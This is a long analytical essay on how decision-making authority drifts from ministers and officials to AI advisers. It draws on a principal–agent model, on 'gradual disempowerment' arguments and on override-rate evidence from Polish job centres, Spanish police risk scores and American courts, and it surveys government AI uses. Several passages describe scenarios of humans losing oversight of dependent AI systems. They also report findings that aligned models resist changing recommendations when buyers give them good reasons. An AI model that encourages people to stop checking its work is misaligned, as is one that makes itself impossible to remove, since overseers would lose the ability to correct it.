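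Good performance figures can also shift authority to an adviser. In the model, an adviser whose pay depends on results works harder and needs less watching, and both effects give him more say. The paper mentions General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters paid little attention to its established businesses and managed them through budgets and bonuses. By the same reasoning, a ministry whose AI system passes every accuracy test has a good reason to stop reading its drafts.

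### Where the model is too comfortable

The minister in the model knows α, which never changes, but a real minister has to guess it. Suppose she believes it is 0.9 when it has fallen to 0.5, perhaps because an update changed how the system weighs farm incomes against clean water. She keeps checking as before, the adviser still settles 81 per cent of matters, and the signed papers look much the same. But her payoff is now about 0.54, lower than it was with the ordinary adviser.

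She could catch the error most directly in matters where she and the adviser both know the facts, because there she can compare his proposal with her own best choice. That happens in 30 per cent of matters with the ordinary adviser and about 14 per cent with the better one, so she has fewer chances to test his agreement with her when she relies on it more. Water samples might reveal the error some years after the rule took effect.

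Signing blind may also be riskier in practice than in the model, where the adviser's favourite project never leaves the minister worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that things change if one of the serious options would do her real harm. Even an uninformed minister then keeps some power, because she can refuse to sign until the adviser has ruled out the harmful option. This works only if he can give her evidence she can verify.

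The examples above also hold e fixed, while in the original paper the adviser is a person who puts in less effort if he expects his boss to overrule him. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which brought the model into AI research, notes that a principal may therefore do better by staying ignorant, because this makes her promise not to interfere believable. Software that a ministry has already installed doesn't need this encouragement, so keeping e fixed is a fair simplification here, and the argument gives a minister little reason to leave her papers unread.

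A more serious omission is that the model has no voters. α measures only how well the adviser's choices suit the minister. A system could match her wishes almost perfectly while neither of them served the public. It could also serve the public better than she would, in which case voters would benefit from her loss of control.

### Losing the people who could check

When the specialists who can judge a study of fertiliser run-off retire and the ministry doesn't replace them, checking advice becomes harder and c rises. Nobody may mind while the better adviser is in place, because doubling c then lowers the minister's payoff only from 0.87 to 0.86 (see the table), which no annual review would pick up. Without the adviser, doubling c halves the payoff, from 0.50 to 0.25, but the ministry would discover this loss only when it tried to do without the system.

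Kulveit and colleagues argue that the decline can begin before the software is good enough to replace anyone. They call this anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training staff for it and students choose other careers. The resulting shortage becomes a reason to buy the software. A twenty-year-old agronomist deciding whether to specialise in river chemistry will consider what the ministry says it will automate, even if that plan later fails.

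*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models skill and reliance on AI as two quantities that change together. Its theorems show how delegating can bring a short-term gain but a long-term loss, and how starting points can fall into two regions that lead to different outcomes. Two offices that began almost alike, but on opposite sides of the boundary between these regions, would drift apart. A pause or a training course might therefore change the long-run outcome for an office near the boundary but do little for one far from it. These results are mathematical, and how fast officials really lose skills has to be measured.

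### The supplier's share

Ministries usually buy access to a company's language model rather than build their own, and the company has already trained the model to give some kinds of answer more readily than others. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements writing in a personal capacity, examines what the buyer can still change. Park describes three levels of control. The supplier trains the model, the organisation writes the model's instructions and arranges the workflow, and the user asks the questions. The organisation and the user can move the model's recommendations within a certain range, but they can't widen it.

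Park defines the range using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Suppose a model recommends option B over option A in 90 per cent of runs when the question is neutral. New instructions would have to shift its behaviour by a distance of about 0.51 to bring it to an even split. The distance is 1.61 if the model starts at 99 per cent, and 2.76 if it starts at 99.9 per cent. If the training allows less movement than the required distance, no instruction will reverse the recommendation, however good the buyer's reasons are.

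To see whether such limits matter in practice, Park gave 20 two-option business decisions to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after the training that aligns a model with its developer's values. The aligned Llama was substantially less able than the unaligned one to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it good reason to. GPT and Claude were about as rigid as the aligned Llama, or more so. In a second task, the models ranked the groups affected by a decision. Alignment changed whose interests came first but did not make the ranking neutral.

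The comparison between the two Llamas is the best evidence here, because they differ in their alignment training. The cause of the rigidity in GPT and Claude has to be inferred, since their developers do not publish the details of their training. Some of the rigidity is deliberate and welcome, because a buyer should not be able to talk a model into recommending that a factory hide a safety defect. The experiments covered management decisions, not public policy, and left out organisations that run a model on their own machines and control its training. Even so, the second task is directly relevant to the fertiliser file, where the ranking of three limits depends on whether farmers or anglers come first.

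Park applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to this situation and calls it stacked delegation, meaning that the manager delegates to a system whose limits somebody else sets. The ministry could retrain or reassign a human adviser who kept favouring farmers. With the AI system, it can rewrite the prompts or change supplier, but a new supplier brings its own priorities. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) likewise argues that, across public administration, outside vendors, standard tools and shared infrastructure reduce a government's control over what it delegates.

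*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes governments, especially in the Global South, that have formal authority over digital systems but do not control the infrastructure those systems run on. These governments must choose which foreign power's data and computing equipment to rely on. Technology companies now offer them "sovereign AI". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares these offers with the concessions that foreign oil companies once obtained. It notes that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to extract a resource while the AI companies present themselves as providing one, but adds that this presentation can hide what the AI companies take in return.

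When authority moves to a supplier, it is still held by people at a company, but they may not realise they are exercising it. The engineers who decided how a model should weigh competing interests were probably thinking about millions of customers and had no view on fertiliser. They may have determined the order of the minister's three options without knowing that her country has a river problem.

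### Pressure from outside the ministry

A minister who disliked this could in principle go back to human drafters, but Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why governments would find that hard. First, states compete, and one that relies on slower human judgement in defence or economic planning may fall behind its rivals. Second, AI is likely to be cheaper than officials in the long run and can apply a policy more consistently. Third, unlike officials, AI systems that work as intended do not take bribes, build up a following or refuse an order on principle. A ruler might therefore adopt them to hold more power, and might succeed for a while.

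*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how competition makes organisations increasingly dependent on AI systems. Once these systems set the pace, an organisation needs more of them to keep up, and eventually it cannot remove them without risking collapse, much as a country cannot switch off its power grid. The argument is strongest for the armed forces, where being slower than an enemy could be fatal. It is much weaker for a fertiliser rule, because no rival state will exploit a month's delay in issuing it. If competition drives the change, defence ministries should lose control well before agriculture ministries.

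Dependence also makes stopping harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the immediate disadvantages of restraining its development will grow and become more visible, even if the dangers of continuing are greater. It suggests that restraint should ideally leave existing systems running, which would make it much easier to accept, but a ministry that already depended on one of those systems would remain just as dependent on it.

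The most ambitious part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a comparison with rentier states, which live on revenue from resources such as oil. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that states provided schools and eventually conceded political rights because they needed taxes, soldiers and skilled workers. A government with oil revenue can leave its citizens largely untaxed, which gives them less reason to take part in politics, and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's income, the state could live on taxing the profits from AI in much the same way.

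The comparison with oil states has two weaknesses. First, oil does not always have this effect. Norway found large reserves in 1969 and is still a democracy, which suggests that such income does less damage where strong institutions came first, as they did in most of the countries now adopting AI fastest. Second, and more important here, oil money frees a ruler from depending on citizens but does not take over the ruler's decisions. Identifiable people usually hold a great deal of power in a rentier state, so the comparison explains how voters might lose influence but not how ministers would. To explain that, the argument has to rely on AI making drafts easier to produce and harder to check.

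*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. It accepts the rentier argument and concludes that parliaments should pass such a tax soon, while governments still have a reason to care about the people it would support.

### Objections to the argument from incentives

The fullest published criticism comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat technology as the driver of history and people as passive. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback loop makes things worse. Workers lose influence, so the state takes less interest in them, which reduces their influence further, and no strike or new party interrupts the process. Jedlička finds this implausible because people respond to what they think is happening. Just as depositors can make a bank fail by believing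 that it will, citizens who believe that machines are taking over their government might organise against a takeover long before it happens. The resulting conflict could shape events more than the technology does. He calls such a break, set off by the mere expectation of advanced AI, a social singularity.

This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance and argue that it will lose, because firms and officials who hold out will give way to those who don't, and because a state with automated police could stop protests early. The point about police assumes that much of the change has already happened. Until then, police officers can refuse orders and farmers can block roads with tractors. Neither side offers a way to measure how strong the opposition would be, and Jedlička describes his own historical parallels as mainly heuristic.

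People also need something visible to oppose. They notice when they lose a job, so the economic part of the scenario would probably meet the resistance that Jedlička expects. But no one visibly loses anything when a minister first signs a draft that nobody in her department could have written.

Legal scholars tend to put more trust in formal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal responsibility for AI agents, argues in response to the worry about disempowerment that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They probably will, but Kulveit and colleagues' scenario already assumes that voting continues. Formal powers still matter a good deal, because a parliament that has kept the right to ban a system can do so at any time, provided the ministry can still work without it.

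A more technical objection is that the problem disappears if AI systems reliably do what people ask of them. The minister could ask whether the draft left out anything important and trust the answer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even if each system followed its instructions faithfully, the whole could still drift, because the instructions come from ministries and companies under pressure to compete and save money. This reply works for pressures that nobody chose, but less well for the single file, where a minister could ask an honest and capable AI adviser to do her checking. Checking would then take her little effort, as in the table's fourth row.

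Others argue that people would keep their economic influence if they held shares in AI companies, or if the state taxed the companies' profits and paid everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that state payments would shift leverage from citizens to the government. A government that relies on taxes needs its citizens to be productive, but if citizens lived on state payments, they would depend on the government instead. This argument is persuasive about state payments but less so about shares, which people would own whether or not the government favoured them, as long as the courts protected their property.

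The online essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* criticises the disempowerment argument but accepts that human cultures have so far had to keep their members economically productive in order to survive, and that this limit would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. That scenario assumes a distant and much more automated world. The shift in Aghion and Tirole's model needs only a good adviser and a busy minister, and it can happen one office at a time while the state still depends on its citizens for nearly everything.

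## Do officials correct the machine or sign what it proposes?

Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that busy people with a good adviser will check very little. Some public bodies have the records to test this, because their software logs both its recommendation and the official's decision. The override rate, the share of recommendations that officials change or reject, has ranged from under 1 in 100 among Polish job-centre clerks to more than half among judges in Kentucky. These earlier records come from fixed-rule programs and statistical scores, which are simpler than language models.

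### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, every Polish job centre used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, the program used 24 questions and scored each answer from 0 to 8, with more points for people it treated as harder to employ. Anyone with 23 to 59 points went into the second profile, which had the widest choice of training and subsidies. Anyone with more went into the third, which in practice offered almost nothing. A person who said that the job centre should find them work got 7 points, while one who said they needed its support got none. Someone with 62 points who changed their answer from the first to the second would have dropped to 55 and become eligible for a training course.

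The clerk could accept the profile or choose another. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which clerks chose another in just under 1 in 100 cases. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the figure below 4 per cent. The obvious explanation for such low rates is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it.

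That explanation doesn't fit well, because many of the people using the system had a low opinion of it. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each case and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. They had to write a justification only if they disagreed with the program. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, likewise argues that research on oversight has focused too much on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology all affect how well caseworkers can supervise a program.

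The override rate also missed some of the clerks' influence. Clerks entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that they sometimes used those answers to steer the result. A clerk who did this would be recorded as having accepted the machine's advice. Some offices treated the computer's result as final, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment.

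Any authority the clerks lost went mainly to other people. Civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire. The labour ministry had no direct command over local job centres, but it adjusted the formula so that about 60 per cent of people would fall into the second profile and 20 per cent into each of the others. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent without telling the public. A clerk who signed whatever the program proposed was carrying out a budget decision that officials in Warsaw had already made.

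### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a man who has abused his partner will do so again. An officer answers a list of yes-or-no questions, and the program gives one of five scores, which largely determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers accept the score about 95 per cent of the time, according to officials cited in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

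AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) traces the 95 per cent figure to a 2014 study, and the ministry has revised the program several times since then. The figure also covers only one kind of disagreement, because officers may raise a score but not lower it. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, nevertheless concludes from it that the system effectively decides which protection each woman gets. That reasonably describes what happens to most files, but it doesn't show whether officers agreed with the scores they accepted.

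After a police officer accepts a risk score, it can also influence the judge who is supposed to provide a second check on the police assessment. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband had punched and choked her. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye, and the judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

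The New York Times also found that VioGén had given negligible or low scores to 55 of 98 women (56 per cent) whose partners or former partners later killed them. About 83 per cent of women in the whole caseload had such scores, so women with higher scores were killed at a higher rate, as one would expect if the program had some predictive value. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and sets of cases, and the interior ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment.

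In January 2025 the government announced a new version of the program. According to the New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the new version can no longer give a score of "no risk", and officers must enter more information. Neither change gives officers more time, though a police union had said that some were responsible for more than 100 women each.

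As with VioGén, staff rarely override the risk scores that Catalan prisons use for inmates. *Automating (In)Justice*, an audit of the scores by Eticas, found that staff changed fewer than 5 per cent of the results.

### American judges

Judges in the United States have been much more willing to disagree. Many courts give them a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime if released before trial. In 2011, Kentucky made such scores compulsory and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, about nine in ten defendants would have been released immediately without paying, but only about three in ten were. The law changed decisions at first, but judges gradually returned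 to their old habits.

Lenient recommendations still made judges more lenient in borderline cases, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), in which the economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky cases with and without them. Albright's explanation is that the recommendations protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a violent crime, the judge could say that the official system had advised release.

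Imai and colleagues (2023) used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw the score for some arrested people but not for others. Seeing the score made little difference, on average, to the judge's decisions. But a trial that shows scores for only some cases could underestimate their influence once every file has one. In one model from *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), a judge responds more to recommendations the more often she sees them. The paper shows this possibility mathematically, and measuring it in real courts would take another trial.

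Blame probably explains much of the difference between Kentucky and Poland. If a judge releases someone who goes on to kill, newspapers print the judge's name, but they rarely write about a person kept in jail who would have turned up for trial. Kentucky judges therefore protected themselves by ignoring advice to release people. Polish clerks risked trouble mainly when they rejected the program's result, so accepting it protected them. Judges also have a professional standing that clerks lack, which makes it less risky for them to disagree with a program.

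### Why a low override rate condemns nobody

A good system should rarely need correcting, so a low override rate can mean that officials are careless or that the advice is good. In 2016, López-Ossorio and colleagues, who helped to run VioGén, published a study of 407 cases. The program had rated 211 of the women as facing no appreciable risk, and three of them reported a new attack within three months. An officer with perfect foresight would have raised three of those 211 scores, or 1.4 per cent. Officers who accept 95 per cent of scores already change more than that, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether they would pick the right three women. The study counts only attacks that women reported, so the true number of errors was probably higher.

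Two officials can also have the same override rate but differ greatly in how well they catch errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 are wrong. One official rejects exactly those 30. Her colleague rejects 30 at random, which on average catches about one error and throws out about 29 good recommendations. Both have an override rate of 3 per cent. Only someone who knows which recommendations were wrong, such as an auditor who planted the errors, can tell the two officials apart. Even this would have been difficult in Poland, because the ministry never estimated anyone's chance of finding work, so no fact could prove that a person belonged in another profile.

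Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. At one point, a technical fault caused the program to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though rejecting some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. This is some of the best field evidence that a human check can work, but the workers also had the caller's account and the family's records, and evidently used them.

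### Experiments with civil servants and language models

In an experiment, the researcher decides when the advice is wrong and so knows what a good answer would be. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Most experiments measure errors of commission. A minister whose system leaves out an important study risks an error of omission.

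The main test with civil servants predates widespread government use of language models. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared automation bias with selective adherence, the habit of following advice when it fits one's prior views. The first experiment gave 605 people a prediction and evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. People did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result, but it also found that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a social group, whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm.

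The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not defer more to the algorithm either, but they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the reason was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had recently made officials alert to discrimination by algorithms. If they are right, a public scandal can change how officials treat a machine's advice, though the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

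These experiments are good evidence that people don't trust machines more than human experts, but weaker evidence that officials judge advice independently. An official who signs whatever is proposed would treat an expert and an algorithm the same way. If an AI system replaced that official's human adviser, it would gain as much effective authority as the adviser had.

Newer experiments with AI advice give mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and people who liked AI more also corrected fewer. The effect of effort supports Niu's argument that a polished draft gains power because approving it is easier than redoing it, although labelling data is much simpler than writing a rule about fertiliser.

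*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how far people move towards advice. Its 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, saw numerical advice and then gave a final forecast. When the advice came from two AI sources, their first forecast kept about a third of the weight in the final one. For example, a planner who first expects 100 applications and sees recommendations of 130 and 160 would end up at 130 if the remaining weight is split evenly between the two systems. This is a large shift, but the planner has not simply accepted the systems' advice, and moving towards good advice is often sensible.

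Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no difference in donations between participants who talked to a chatbot, talked to another person or got no advice before deciding. Yet participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. One possible reason is that people know what they care about better than they know how many applications a town will receive. Politicians might likewise keep their own aims while accepting a system's factual claims. Surveys that ask officials how much they trust AI may also be a poor measure of its influence, since participants in this experiment trusted the chatbots more but did not donate differently.

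None of these experiments involved officials deciding real cases. They show how people can respond to AI advice under controlled conditions, and the rates may be quite different in an office with deadlines, colleagues and consequences.

### What makes people check

The effort of checking matters in several of these studies, and a heavy workload makes every check harder. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) draws on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes over-reliance to how people divide their attention. People with many demands on their attention are especially likely to skip an independent check of a machine's output. Training officials to be sceptical will therefore do little if they still have only three minutes per file.

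Fluent explanations can make this worse. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, a language model's fluent explanations make its answers more credible. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A draft fertiliser rule that cites the page of the study behind each figure could help an official find a mistake, whereas a well-written paragraph about "balancing the evidence" would probably just reassure her. *Trusting the Tool* also mentions research in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood a subject well but had learned the least about it.

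Presenting the advice differently can also change the result. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI help for people who had to choose the legal provision under which to report illegal online content. The conventional version recommended an answer and explained it. The alternative, called evaluative AI, set out evidence for and against the options and left the choice to the user. When the AI was wrong, people using the evaluative version chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often than people using the conventional one. This large effect suggests that some of what looks like human laziness is caused by software that recommends a single answer.

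Whether people correct a machine also depends on when they see its advice. Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice misled participants more when they saw it before making their own judgement. Ujué Agudo has recommended that officers using systems like VioGén record their own assessment before seeing the score. But they would then have to do the work the software was supposed to save them, and overworked officers might soon enter a guess instead.

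The last influence is blame. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) Elish argues that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the expense of the person operating it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly by hand. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had reduced their practice at manual flying.

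Agudo sees the same pattern in VioGén, where officers are blamed for failing to monitor a system that gets the credit for success. Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can help vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. Agencies do not always avoid it, however. In 2020, Escarraman's family won a judgment against the Spanish state itself for failing to assess her risk properly.

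People who expect to take the blame for a decision may check it more carefully if they have time and can defend a different answer. An officer with 100 cases has little time and would struggle to defend a different answer, and the safest thing she can do is follow the procedure and record that she did. Her signature then makes someone answerable for the decision but adds little judgement to it.

### From case files to ministers

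The evidence supports a fairly narrow claim about individual cases. People who handle many similar files, have little time and must justify any disagreement usually leave a machine's recommendations unchanged, including some that are wrong. But Kentucky's judges often rejected the advice, and Allegheny's call workers noticed some of the errors, so deference depends heavily on the job.

Ministers do a different job from any of these people, and nobody appears to have published an override rate for them. Such a rate would be hard to define. A job-centre clerk accepts the proposed profile or picks another of the three, but a minister may accept a fertiliser limit, delay it by a year and exempt small farms, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of the recommendation she has rejected. Ministers also make far fewer decisions, each unlike the last, so researchers would struggle to find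 enough comparable cases.

The minister may not know that she is reviewing a machine's work. A junior official might accept an AI-written draft, a senior one might improve its wording, and the minister might then trust it because two people have already approved it. Each could reasonably assume that another had checked the evidence, much as the judge in Escarraman's case relied on a score that had come through the police.

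Ministers are more like the judges than the clerks in having their own standing, and voters know whom to blame. That should make ministers willing to reject advice on subjects voters notice, such as the price of petrol. On an obscure technical rule, rejecting the draft would bring a minister extra work and little credit, so she may behave more like a Polish clerk. This is a guess based on the incentives, and an experiment with senior politicians could prove it wrong.

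Parliaments publish their amendments, so researchers could easily count the changes made to AI-drafted bills, but the count would be hard to interpret because most members vote with their party. A parliament that changed nothing all year might have stopped reading its bills, or the government might have had a large and obedient majority.

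## What part do AI systems now play in government?

Governments in late 2026 mostly use AI systems to sort, summarise and draft. The programs that take decisions without a person tend to be much simpler ones that apply fixed rules. A scale of six steps, from the smallest official role to the largest, makes the examples easier to compare:

- Gathers: the system finds, sorts or summarises material.
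- Ranks: it puts cases or options in order, or marks some for attention.
- Drafts: it writes text that a person can edit.
- Recommends: it proposes what to do.
- Decides unless stopped: its output takes effect unless a person steps in.
- Decides: its output takes effect before any person has looked at it.

The scale describes official roles, which are a poor guide to actual authority. A program that calculates income tax from a published formula is classed as deciding, though it has no influence over tax policy. By contrast, a program that picks the thirty studies in the agriculture minister's file could shape the rule she signs, even though its official role is only to gather information.

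### Sorting what the public sends in

A 2025 British government review of the water industry received more than 50,000 responses. Officials sorted them into themes with Consult, a tool built by the government's own AI team. According to the government, Consult took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). The government estimates that using such tools everywhere would save 75,000 days of manual work a year.

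The experts spent 22 hours on 50,000 responses, or about a second and a half each, so they can't have read them all. At two minutes each, they would have read 660. If they picked those at random, a point raised by only 30 people would have had about a one-in-three chance of appearing among them. They may have checked the themes instead, but they couldn't have told from a list of themes whether the program had missed one. An earlier trial on about 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation is more reassuring, because officials sorted the same replies by hand and the government said that the results nearly matched.

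Consult identifies themes in responses to public consultations, but ministers still choose the policy. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the British Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still have to check whether the themes are accurate, and that governments should declare when they use such tools.

Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, worries more about where the responses come from. People in Britain can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications, and a campaign or a foreign state could use AI to send a ministry thousands of plausible letters. The ministry might then need AI to sort letters written by AI. Schmitz suggests limiting each citizen to one submission.

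### Parliaments

The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, find overlaps and flag possible filibusters. It has good reason to want this help, because in 2015 Senator Roberto Calderoli used a program to generate about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. Flagging amendments as obstruction goes beyond gathering them into groups, because it ranks them, and a small party could lose its debate if nobody checked a wrong flag. The lower house has backed a separate project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards.

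Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a program called Ulysses that analyses and classifies legislative documents. According to Stokel-Walker, the chamber is adding an internal chatbot and making it easier for staff to use commercial ones such as Claude and Gemini. The original program gathers information, but a chatbot can also make recommendations if staff ask for them, so its official role is a poor guide to how they use it.

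In 2025, New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested using AI to write first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill. The office was concerned about relying too heavily on the system and about where the data would go. Explanatory notes have no legal force of their own, but a busy member of parliament may read them instead of the clauses.

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, then told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had written it. He had kept this from his colleagues because he thought they would otherwise refuse to vote on it. The aim was Rosário's own, but he said that ChatGPT had added useful provisions he hadn't thought of, such as a deadline for replacing a stolen meter. The council might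 still have passed the ordinance if Rosário had written every word himself.

Parliaments also miss errors made by human drafters. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a mistake in gambling legislation. The mistake let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI. Such checks would help members catch errors they had missed, which is the opposite of the danger Niu describes.

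### Rules and advice

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes that ProPublica obtained, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a rule did not have to be perfect or even very good, only good enough. Gemini would write the drafts, but the wish for quick, adequate rules came from Zerzan, a political appointee. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that judges may strike down such rules if the department skips legally required steps.

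An earlier American tool recommended which rules to abolish. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in early 2025, built it to review about 200,000 federal regulations and pick out those that no law required. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that staff hoped to scrap half of all federal regulations. The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks, and one employee said it had misread the law in places. People chose the target of half, but the choice of which rules to scrap depended partly on the tool, and a department that reviews a hundred sections a day will struggle to notice every misreading.

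The United Arab Emirates has announced plans for AI systems to advise on legislation and in cabinet. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the cabinet had approved an office whose AI system would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public service data, and regularly suggest changes to the law. The government expected to make laws 70 per cent faster. Two months later the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. The announcements don't show how often ministers would follow either system's advice. Because ruling families hold power in the Emirates, any authority that moved to AI there would come from them rather than from voters.

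Some politicians consult chatbots. Ulf Kristersson, as Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in 2025 that he often used one for a second opinion, and Michal says that he uses AI regularly. The only detailed record comes from Britain, where *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. At his request, the chatbot had also recommended podcasts for him to appear on, though this was advice about publicity.

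### Programs that act

The Polish job-centre profiles and the Spanish police risk scores belong higher on the scale. Their results take effect unless someone overrides them, but each result applies only to an individual person and follows rules that officials wrote.

Since 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to issue assessments entirely by computer when nothing in the return needs an official's attention. German administrative law generally permits full automation only where the authority has no discretion, so a computer may apply a rule but may not weigh competing interests.

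| Use | Step | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Britain | Gathers | Stokel-Walker, from government figures |
| Amendment sorting, Italian Senate | Gathers, ranks | Stokel-Walker |
| Ulysses, Brazil | Gathers | Stokel-Walker |
| Explanatory notes, New Zealand (trial) | Drafts | Stokel-Walker |
| Water-meter ordinance, Porto Alegre | Drafts | Associated Press |
| Transport rules, United States (planned) | Drafts | ProPublica |
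| Deregulation tool, United States | Recommends | The Washington Post |
| Law-making system, Emirates (announced) | Recommends | Financial Times |
| Job-centre profiles, Poland (ended 2019) | Decides unless stopped | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska |
| Police risk scores, Spain | Decides unless stopped | The New York Times |
| Routine tax assessments, Germany | Decides | German tax law |

The language models in the table gather information, draft text and make recommendations. The systems that make decisions, either outright or unless someone stops them, are older programs doing narrower jobs. So far, these language models have not been given official power to decide, though they are the more technically sophisticated software.

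### Albania's minister

One government, Albania's, has officially put an AI system in its cabinet. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella minister of state for artificial intelligence and gave it a role in public tenders for government contracts. He promised that the tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to the German broadcaster DW.

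On 18 September parliament watched a recorded video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, said she had no personal ambitions or interests. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes. Rama's Socialists then approved the cabinet. A month later Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament.

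Diella never had a ministry of its own. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) notes that it has no building, staff or budget, and that the government named nobody as legally responsible for its decisions. The decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. Two weeks after the appointment, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded that Diella was not really part of the government. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who would be accountable for any decisions Diella made.

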